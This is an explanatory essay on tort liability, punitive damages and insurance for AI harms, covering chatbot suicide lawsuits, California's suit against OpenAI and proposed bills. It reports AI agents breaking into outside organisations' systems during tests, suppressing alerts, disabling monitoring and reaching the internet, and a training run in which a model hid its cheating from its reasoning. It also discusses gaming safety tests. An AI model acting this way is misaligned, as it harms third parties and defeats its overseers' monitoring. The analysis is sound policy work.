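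Supporters reply that the charity would need to fund only the first few cases. Once those had shown which arguments win, lawyers who work for a share of the damages would bring the rest. AI safety organisations could also file amicus briefs, which advise a court on someone else's case. Filing a brief would cost far less than a lawsuit, and many plaintiffs already have the money to sue.

Lawsuits might also misdirect safety work toward whatever costs companies most in court. Wentworth accepts this risk but thinks it is easier to redirect a company that already bases its release decisions on legal risk than to get a company to start doing so. A critic answered that by then the companies would be lobbying to keep liability from covering catastrophic risks. Wentworth replied that any policy able to stop a profitable release means a fight with the companies, and that the public fears AI enough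 for the companies to lose.

The objection about misuse is harder to answer. If a teenager forges a driving licence in Photoshop, nobody blames Adobe, and making Adobe pay might leave the public with worse software. Wentworth answers that liability isn't a ban, because a company whose model creates far more value than damage can compensate the victims and still make money, as employers do under workers' compensation. But car makers pay when a badly made battery catches fire, not when a drunk driver hits a tree. They also collect only part of the value cars create, so a rule that charged them for all the harm cars cause could stop them selling cars that are worth having.

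### What a plaintiff must prove

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she can safely take three times the maximum dose of a common painkiller, and her liver fails. Her chances of recovering damages depend partly on where she lives, because tort law comes mostly from state courts. They also depend on the terms she accepted when she signed up, which may require private arbitration or bar her from joining a class action. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, probably doesn't protect the company, because its own model generated the answer.

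Her safest claim is negligence, which Ramakrishnan considers the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Because her injury is physical, the company owed her a duty of care, and the dispute will be over whether it met that duty. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Breaking a law meant to prevent that kind of injury can be enough to establish that the company breached its duty. Obeying every regulation helps the company but does not guarantee that it will win.

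Her lawyers will need experts to show what better testing would have found, and many of those experts have professional or social ties to the companies. Ramakrishnan would reduce this burden with a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine, which resembles the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody was careless without hearing how it happened. Similarly, a jury could infer carelessness if a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, or did something that would be a crime if a human did it. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. The overdose advice might count as a malfunction because it was plainly wrong, but a plausible diagnosis that proved mistaken would not.

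The woman could also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. A manufacturing defect usually means that one item came out wrong, and every copy of the model has the same flaw, so this probably isn't one. She would have to argue that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate. Courts in some states ask whether a design was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, which is a fairly easy test for her to meet. Courts in others ask whether the company could reasonably have adopted a safer design, and for that she would again need experts.

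All this assumes that a chatbot is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that software was usually not considered a product unless it was part of a physical one. Even a ruling that software is a product would not help people injured by a stolen model, or by many of the models that developers give away.

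Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities doesn't require a sale. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how serious the risk is, whether reasonable care could remove most of it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to the community. They rarely recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous, and they generally don't hold companies strictly liable on this basis for selling a dangerous object, such as a gun, that someone else then uses. The woman's claim under this rule would almost certainly fail, because answering health questions is neither unusual nor exceptionally dangerous.

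Hugging Face would have a better argument over the break-in of July 2026, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. But OpenAI found that ordinary safeguards would have made the attack much less likely, which weakens the claim by suggesting that reasonable care could have removed much of the danger. Under the latest edition of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan therefore expects such claims to become harder to sustain as more companies build models that can mount cyberattacks, even though the danger would be growing.

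Whichever rule applies, the woman must show that the advice caused her injury, which should be fairly easy if she kept a record of the conversation. When a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If the victim does find out, a court will ask whether the developer could have foreseen the crime, and the companies' own warnings about misuse make it easier to prove that the developer could. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, because judges thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or difficult for courts to manage. States could well differ in how they treat AI developers.

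Other organizations may also change a model before it hurts anyone. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. The patient may have a good claim against the university, but probably not against the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless.

### The limits on punitive damages

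Even a plaintiff who wins will rarely recover much more than her own losses. Punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that plaintiffs could seldom prove either in cases of AI harm. A company that worked hard to make its model safe and failed was neither malicious nor reckless, even if the model could have killed millions.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In 1996 the Supreme Court overturned a $2 million punitive award to a man whose new car BMW had repainted without telling him, because his actual loss was only $4,000. In 2003 the court added that punitive damages much more than nine times the compensatory damages would rarely satisfy due process. That limit would remove almost everything Weil's formula adds.

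| Example | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages under Weil's formula | Ratio | Punitive damages at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's 100 trial patients | $10 million | $2 billion | 200 to 1 | $90 million |
| The deceived patient in the example with two patients | $3 million | $75 billion | 25,000 to 1 | $27 million |

An earlier case gives near-miss damages some support. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages against TXO, an energy company that had tried to cheat another company out of oil and gas royalties, although the actual loss was only $19,000. The main opinion compared the award with the millions the victim would have lost if the scheme had worked.

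In that case, though, the threatened loss would have fallen on the party that sued. In a 2007 tobacco case, the court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, although they may consider the danger to others when judging how badly the company behaved. An award of $75 billion for a risk to everyone alive would be very hard to defend under that rule.

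Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, because the damages are meant to deter. Neither could remove the constitutional limit. A statute that announced the damages in advance would meet one of the Supreme Court's concerns, that defendants should have fair notice of the penalty. Without such a statute, a US court today would probably limit near-miss damages to a small multiple of the victim's losses, if it awarded them at all.

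### Should careful developers pay?

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule because AI's benefits, like its harms, often go to people who have no dealings with the developer. Suppose a developer can let its chatbot answer questions about medicine doses. The answers are worth $10 million a year to society, but the developer earns only $1 million from them. Even with every reasonable precaution, mistakes will cause $3 million of harm. Society would gain $7 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $2 million, so it would make the chatbot refuse to answer. Under negligence, a developer that took those precautions would not be liable for the mistakes, so it would keep its $1 million and let the chatbot answer.

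The example can also favour strict liability. If the unavoidable harm were $15 million, society would lose $5 million a year, but a careful developer would keep offering the feature unless a court found it unreasonable to offer it at all.

Weil would pay developers for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still charge them for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about any particular feature. In the first example, the government would have to pay the developer more than $2 million specifically for answering questions about doses, and do the same for countless other uses. Few officials would know enough to set the payments. Ramakrishnan also points to vaccines. Liability has probably driven some of them from the market even though they did far more good than harm.

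Strict liability looks especially harsh when someone misuses a model. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities would avoid this result, but someone would have to decide which abilities count. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both attackers who exploit them and defenders who repair them. Once many such models exist, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers.

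Weil's best argument is that strict liability gives developers more reason to invent new precautions. Under negligence, a court asks whether the developer took the precautions a reasonable company would have taken, which mostly means established ones. A developer that already takes those precautions gains little from discovering a better method. Under strict liability, it saves money whenever it finds a way to prevent harm. This matters more for AI than for most technologies because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable.

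Each rule has a different effect on what the public learns. A plaintiff who must prove negligence has a reason to search the company's records, and the findings can damage the company's reputation more than the award does. But a negligence rule also gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, since a record of what they knew could help a future plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate, count an investigation as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for certain risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is partly perverse and that the United States urgently needs regulators who can check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

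The two positions overlap in practice. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would make developers pay in many of the clearest cases, and Weil accepts that other policies must supplement liability. They disagree most about risks that remain after a developer has taken every known precaution. Strict liability is easiest to justify when an AI agent attacks strangers without being told to, because the attack itself has no benefit to society that a developer might withhold to avoid liability, and hardest to justify when a user misuses something helpful.

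Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, describe tort as useful mainly for filling the gap until governments regulate AI properly. Courts can adapt the standard of care to new technology one case at a time, and a company would find it harder to influence many state courts than one federal agency. But liability deters only companies that recognise the danger. If five companies estimate the harm that a risky kind of model would cause, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release it, even if that estimate is badly wrong. A regulation would apply to the overconfident company too. Weil replies that regulators are good at enforcing established safety practices, which AI doesn't yet have.

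Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of laws that would protect companies from lawsuits if they met certain safety standards. Such laws would reduce uncertainty, but they would also remove much of the reason for companies to exceed those standards while the best methods are still changing.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The first major lawsuits over general-purpose AI mostly concern chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Ramakrishnan records that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four related ones.

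These cases partly confirm the critics' warning about settlements. The companies did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. But the judge's ruling is public, and it came seven months after Garcia sued, much sooner than a trial would have. Other plaintiffs can cite it, although it doesn't bind other courts.

In November 2025, while the lawsuits were under way, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This is the kind of change Wentworth hopes for, because the company withdrew a product from some customers instead of only adjusting the model. The lawsuits probably contributed, but regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so this is not clean evidence that test cases work.

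OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch a model a day ahead of Google. Such allegations support Ramakrishnan's view that plaintiffs already have good reasons to look for carelessness, because proving it can raise damages. Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2025, four of them over deaths. In December the bank handling a dead woman's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her.

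Governments have also begun to sue. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight US states had sued OpenAI by mid-November, contending that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

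These lawsuits fit Wentworth's strategy better than Weil's. The injuries are serious and the victims are easy to identify, but when a chatbot agrees too readily with a disturbed user, that is weak evidence that the system might seize power.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, which makes this lawsuit much closer to a near-miss case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI itself has described the attack as a warning shot.

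The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission and by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the danger careless testing poses to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its benefit to society.

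This approach avoids several obstacles that Hugging Face would face in a negligence case. The state is suing on the public's behalf, so its case doesn't depend on how much Hugging Face lost or whether tort law covers the cost of the clean-up. The state can also ask the court to order safer testing, which would reduce the risk directly without requiring an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost.

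However, public nuisance is an uncertain basis for the case. California's courts accepted such a claim over lead paint, and three manufacturers eventually agreed to pay $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over opioids in 2021. OpenAI can argue that it has already improved its safeguards and that a break-in at one company is not an injury to the public.

Besides the court order, California wants OpenAI to return money it obtained unfairly, surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. The state has named two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add 100 more. If a court counted each of 80 reported incidents as one violation by each named company, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. The profits from testing an unreleased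 model would be hard to identify. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it trains and tests models could therefore matter more than the money.

The complaint also illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may decide to publish less, especially if states punish companies that report problems and ignore those that don't look for any. A coalition of state attorneys general is pressing OpenAI for more transparency about the July breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

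No court had ruled on California's claims by the time of these reports. Even if the state wins, the case would set no precedent for near-miss damages, because the state is not seeking any.

### Bills that would change the rules

Several proposals in Congress would remove obstacles facing the woman with the overdose. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that people could sue developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or strict liability. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights. The Act would also cover harm that occurred before it passed, which could lead to a constitutional challenge.

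Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, covers more kinds of loss. Developers could owe damages for financial harm, harm to reputation and psychological anguish as well as physical injuries, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). That would help the fraud victims who have no negligence claim today. A House Democrat has also proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

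The SAFE AI Act is the proposal most relevant to intermediate disasters. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced the act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

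Such a rule would fit the attack on Hugging Face very well, since Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI did not intend the attack. It would probably not help the woman who overdosed, because she was a user, and it might not cover crimes that a user intended. So it would apply mainly where Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is weakest. But unless the bill also provided for punitive damages, victims could recover only their actual losses.

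Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is delay, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The two main competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

An earlier Senate draft might have done so. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026) described a plan that combined a duty of care for AI companies, power to block unsafe models, and a federal override of state AI laws. Depending on the override's wording, such a plan could give plaintiffs a new federal standard while abolishing stricter state rules. A state liability law is therefore a less reliable threat to developers than it appears.

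States have gone further than Congress. Ramakrishnan lists a California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A Florida bill would let children and their guardians claim up to $10,000 for each violation by a companion chatbot's operator, and a Michigan bill would allow punitive damages for children harmed by such chatbots. These measures make some lawsuits easier, but they focus more on chatbots than on loss of control.

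A Rhode Island bill from 2025 came closer to Weil's approach. It would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the system, if a human who behaved the same way would have been liable. Victims would not have had to prove that the developer was careless, but developers would not have had to pay for near misses. No state has adopted Weil's full scheme, in which a developer pays for an uninsurable risk after a smaller accident.

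### Europe

Developers could avoid some American liability by moving elsewhere. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce one another's tort judgments, but doubts it is feasible. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make lawsuits easier within the European Union. It would have helped victims obtain evidence from companies and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

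The EU's revised Product Liability Directive still offers some of the same help, for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The woman with the overdose would have a much easier case under these rules, but Hugging Face couldn't use them because only individuals can claim.

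European regulators may act over the break-ins instead. According to Reuters (December 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not have to identify an injured individual first, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

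## Whether preventing small accidents would prevent large ones

Companies that have to pay for small accidents will try to have fewer of them. The liability argument relies on this also making a catastrophe less likely, but Weil accepts that it might not. He told Filan that developers might "iron out" the failures that lead to lawsuits without solving the catastrophic problem. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he called this a Goodhart problem, meaning that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it.

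An AI agent might sometimes break into other companies' computers to finish its tasks. Its developer could retrain it to stay within its authority, but that might take a year and might fail. The developer could instead install a filter that cuts the agent's connection whenever it contacts a company likely to sue. The filter could prevent most of the lawsuits within a week, but the agent would be just as likely to attempt break-ins, and a more capable successor might find a way around the filter.

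### How the elasticity term should help

Weil's formula for near-miss damages is meant to make the filter a poor investment. Suppose the agent's expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion. It could also cause two kinds of smaller accident, break-ins and prescription errors, each with an expected harm of $5 million. The break-ins have an elasticity of 1 if the developer prevents them by retraining, and the prescription errors have an elasticity of 0.2.

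| Precaution | Expected saving in compensatory damages | Expected saving in punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that halves break-ins and the catastrophic risk | $2.5 million | $1 billion |
| Medical data that halves prescription errors and cuts the catastrophic risk by 10% | $2.5 million | $200 million |
| Filter that halves break-ins and leaves the catastrophic risk alone | $2.5 million | Nothing |

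With compensatory damages alone, the developer would choose the cheapest precaution, probably the filter. With Weil's punitive damages, it would save far more by retraining. The filter would save nothing, because awards grow as accidents become rarer and the developer would still expect to pay $2 billion. This assumes that courts allow for the chance that no accident happens, which is unclear from Weil's writings. If every accident led to the same $2 billion award, halving the number of accidents would halve the damages the developer expects to pay.

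The example also shows that elasticity depends on the precaution as much as on the accident. The break-ins have an elasticity of 1 if the precaution is retraining, but zero if it is the filter. Under Weil's comment, courts should consider the most cost-effective way of preventing the victim's injury. If that is the filter, the victims of a break-in have almost no claim to punitive damages, although a break-in is much better evidence of danger than a wrong prescription. To avoid this result, a court would have to disregard cheap fixes and ask what would have cured the underlying fault.

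Even a perfect estimate of elasticity is of no use if the developer eliminates compensable accidents altogether, because without an accident there is no plaintiff, and the developer pays nothing however large the remaining risk. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* concedes this exception.

A developer with limited money benefits well before it reaches zero. In the next table, the catastrophic risk stays at $2 billion and only the chance of a smaller accident changes.

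| Chance of a smaller accident | Award needed | Expected payment with unlimited money | Expected payment if the developer can pay $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 5% | $40 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $2 billion | $400 million |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Zero | None | Nothing | Nothing |

If the chance of an accident is 5%, halving the catastrophic risk through the retraining would save this developer $1 billion in expected liability. Using the filter to reduce the chance of an accident to 0.1% would save it almost twice as much, $1.96 billion, even if the catastrophic risk stayed the same.

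### Hiding accidents

A developer might also let accidents happen and keep quiet about them. If a break-in would lead to a $40 billion award, a one-percentage-point drop in the chance that the victim finds out is worth $400 million to the developer. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, courts should raise awards when injurers often escape liability, but larger awards also make escaping more valuable. Staying silent would sometimes take little effort, since victims do not always notice a break-in.

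Training can have a similar effect on an AI model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem. The figures come from the company's full safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions that looked like cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. At those rates, for every 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been roughly 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, the model continued to discuss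 its cheating about as often as before.

This is only an analogy for liability. The penalty changed the model directly, without anyone deciding to hide anything, whereas a company's managers can weigh the consequences of getting caught. But in both cases, a penalty that depends on visible evidence can remove the evidence without fixing the problem. Google tries to avoid this in its own training with a policy, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, of using its monitors' findings to repair training environments but not training models directly against the monitors.

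Near-miss damages could push developers to improve their models' test results rather than their safety. Weil wants juries to rely on safety tests when they estimate the catastrophic risk. If a developer trained its model until it misbehaved in a tenth as many tests, without making it any safer, a jury relying on those tests would put the expected harm at $200 million instead of $2 billion. To prevent this, the tests would have to include some that the developer had never seen and that the model could not recognise as tests.

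### What other industries have found

Safety managers have long believed that small accidents and large ones have the same causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People later drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing the less serious accidents would prevent a proportionate number of the major ones.

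Nobody can check Heinrich's estimate, because the original records are lost. Even an accurate ratio wouldn't prove that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones, because the two can have different causes. Paper cuts are much more common than explosions, but there is no reason to expect that preventing paper cuts would reduce explosions.

US statistics suggest that minor injuries can fall substantially without a similar fall in deaths. Between 2008 and 2018, recorded nonfatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.9 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers, or 28%. The rate of fatal injuries among all workers fell only from 3.7 to 3.5 per 100,000, or about 5%. Some of the fall in minor injuries may be due to employers recording fewer of them, which is a version of the concealment problem.

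Other evidence supports a weaker form of the triangle. In 2018, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found that, among more than 25,000 US mining establishments, those with more of the less severe injuries were also more likely to have a death. Small accidents can therefore help to identify dangerous workplaces, but a particular way of reducing them may not save lives. Better gloves, for example, could lower a mine's injury count without preventing any deaths.

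An oil refinery explosion shows why preventing small AI accidents might not prevent large ones. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and strains. Preventing explosions requires different precautions, which belong to a separate discipline called process safety.

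The relevant small accidents at Texas City were releases of flammable material. US investigators found eight serious ones from the same stack in roughly the previous decade. A liability rule based on all injuries would have led BP to focus on falls, while one based on near misses would have led it to focus on the stack. But the second rule would have worked only if someone had suffered a loss from one of those releases and sued.

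Airlines have learned from near misses, though mostly by forgiving the people who report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The US government then created a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation that did not cause an accident can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

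Aviation combines forgiveness with liability, since people injured in a crash can still sue the airline. AI law could likewise protect a developer that reports a failure before it hurts anyone, while still making it pay for injuries. At present, developers have reason to expect that what they report will be used against them, because California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own disclosures.

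Both kinds of small accident involving AI happened in 2026. Preventing chatbots from encouraging users' delusions may do as little to reduce catastrophic risk as preventing falls did at Texas City. In May 2026, agents left notes for one another and reached the internet. This was more like the earlier releases from the stack, because these agents used some of the same methods as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have had grounds to sue over what the agents did in May.

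### Trout's objections

Trout doubts that courts could easily find smaller harms that correlate with the uninsurable ones, and this doubt is especially serious for AI. Aviation investigators can study thousands of crashes and look for the faults that preceded them, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers have no data to measure the correlation. A court would have to infer it from an explanation of how the system failed, which developers often cannot give.

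Trout warns that awards would also be a noisy signal about what to fix. An award for a break-in wouldn't show whether the company should have spent more on monitoring, isolation or training, and it might not even show that safety was the best investment. Suppose a developer expects to pay $2 billion in punitive damages and could reduce the catastrophic risk by a fifth with $300 million of research. The research would save it $400 million, so it is worth doing. But if the developer first hired lawyers who could reduce any award by 30%, the same research would save only $280 million, and the company would cancel it.

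This objection is weaker when the company already knows what it did wrong. OpenAI, for example, knew without a court ruling that it should have monitored its cybersecurity tests. The noise matters most for dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent, which are also the ones where Weil most wants developers to invent their own precautions.

### The limits that Weil lists

In *The limits of liability*, Weil lists several problems that liability can't solve, including the lack of early accidents.

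| Problem | Why liability does little | Weil's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Too little safety research | Rivals can copy the results, so whoever pays for the research gets only part of the benefit | Prizes, subsidies and philanthropy |
| Election interference and misinformation | The harm is too diffuse for anyone to have a good claim | New policies where AI raises new issues |
| Publishing technical details that help slower rivals catch up | The link to any later injury is too remote | None specific to this problem |
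| Catastrophes without warning shots | Nobody can sue beforehand, and nobody can collect afterwards | None in this article |
| Developers that move abroad | Courts may be unable to seize their assets | Treaties to enforce judgments |
| Governments that build or use AI | They are often immune, and officials care more about politics than damages | AI designed to follow the law |

The research problem would remain even if near-miss damages worked perfectly. Suppose a $500 million project would reduce the expected liability of each of five developers by $200 million. Together they would save $1 billion, so the project is worth doing. But no single developer would pay for it, and each would prefer to wait for another to do so.

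The possibility that a catastrophe might come without smaller accidents first is a more serious problem for the whole argument, and Weil accepts that other policies would have to address it. The four main options all apply before a catastrophe, but they differ in who has to estimate the risk and who bears the loss if the estimate is wrong.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil's own supplement is insurance that scales with what a system can do. A regulator would estimate the greatest harm the system could cause and require the developer to carry that much cover before release. Developers would also need cover before training, based on the abilities they expected the system to have. A company could go ahead if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. Weil prefers this to a licence that officials grant or refuse, because a developer would buy the policy only if it expected the system to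 be worth more than the premium.

A developer owes the premium whether or not there has been an accident, so it can't avoid paying by installing a filter, provided the insurer understands what the filter does. But insurers have limited money too. For a one-in-1,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm, a policy that paid at most $20 billion would cost a little over $20 million, about a 500th of the expected harm. If the regulator required cover for the full $10 trillion, the requirement would amount to a ban, because no insurer could provide that much.

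An insurer without records of past accidents must also find another way to price the risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that it would have to study how a disaster could happen, as nuclear insurers do. Trout proposes making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would cap this liability well above what a developer could pay by itself and require insurance to cover it. Trout suspects that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would make companies reduce their activity rather than take more care. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would not face claims against several of their customers over one event.

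No single insurer could cover such losses, so Trout expects insurers to pool their money. A pool has more reason to pay for safety research than competing insurers do, because no rival can copy the results. It can also send engineers to inspect its customers without the risk of losing them to a more lenient insurer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactor operators' liability to the public, regularly inspects its customers and sends them recommendations.

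Nuclear operators have also policed one another. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they own jointly, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

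The nuclear example is less reassuring about dangers that come without warning. The industry founded the institute in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which was an intermediate disaster. Insurance pools for reactors date from the 1950s, so some private inspection was possible without an accident, but operators accepted stricter inspection only after Three Mile Island. Nuclear engineers also understand how a reactor works much better than AI researchers understand a trained model.

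Insurance sometimes makes safety worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a later paper by Trout, lists cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. This behaviour resembles the gaming that insurance is supposed to prevent. Trout therefore rejects a broad insurance requirement covering routine AI accidents and prefers a narrow one for catastrophes. A few large developers would share a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned together. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it owned alone, because that insurer would have no independent reason to refuse cover. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks a shared insurer of this kind is unlikely to appear unless governments require it.

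### A government insurer

Trout's proposed government fee on large training runs is meant for risks that no private insurer could cover, and a developer would owe it even if it had eliminated every small accident. The government also has a financial reason to charge the fee, because it would probably have to help the victims of any disaster it survived.

Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators because officials multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully. The AI fee could have the same fault, since Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for the software's efficiency. Unless officials also accounted for each developer's precautions, two companies with equally large training runs would pay the same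 fee, even if only one had fixed a dangerous flaw.

Trout's survey of experts is supposed to provide that information. Officials would choose the questions, so developers would know which disasters to work on preventing. But Trout suggests holding the survey once a year and fixing the scale of fees until the next one. On that schedule, a developer might finish several new models before experts could judge its latest precautions.

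Experts also disagree so widely that the fee could depend mainly on whether it is based on the median or the average of their estimates. Suppose 90 out of 100 respondents put the chance that a model causes extinction at one in a billion, and the other ten put it at one in 1,000. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, the median would give a fee of $80 million, and the average would give a fee of about $8 trillion, which amounts to a ban. Paying people to answer honestly would not remove this disagreement, because both groups may already be honest.

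Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, which addresses the first problem in Weil's list. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. Under this formula, called quadratic financing, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that gets $4 million from one developer would receive no public money, while one that gets $1 million from each of four developers would receive $12 million from the government, for a total of $16 million. The formula rewards research that helps many companies, but it also gives a company a reason to split its contribution among several others that secretly act for it. The plan would need rules against this, and Trout accepts that both the survey and the funding method need more testing.

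Neither a company nor the government could pay for an existential disaster. For those risks the scheme amounts to a tax, and it reduces the danger only if the fee changes what developers do.

### Shared liability among developers

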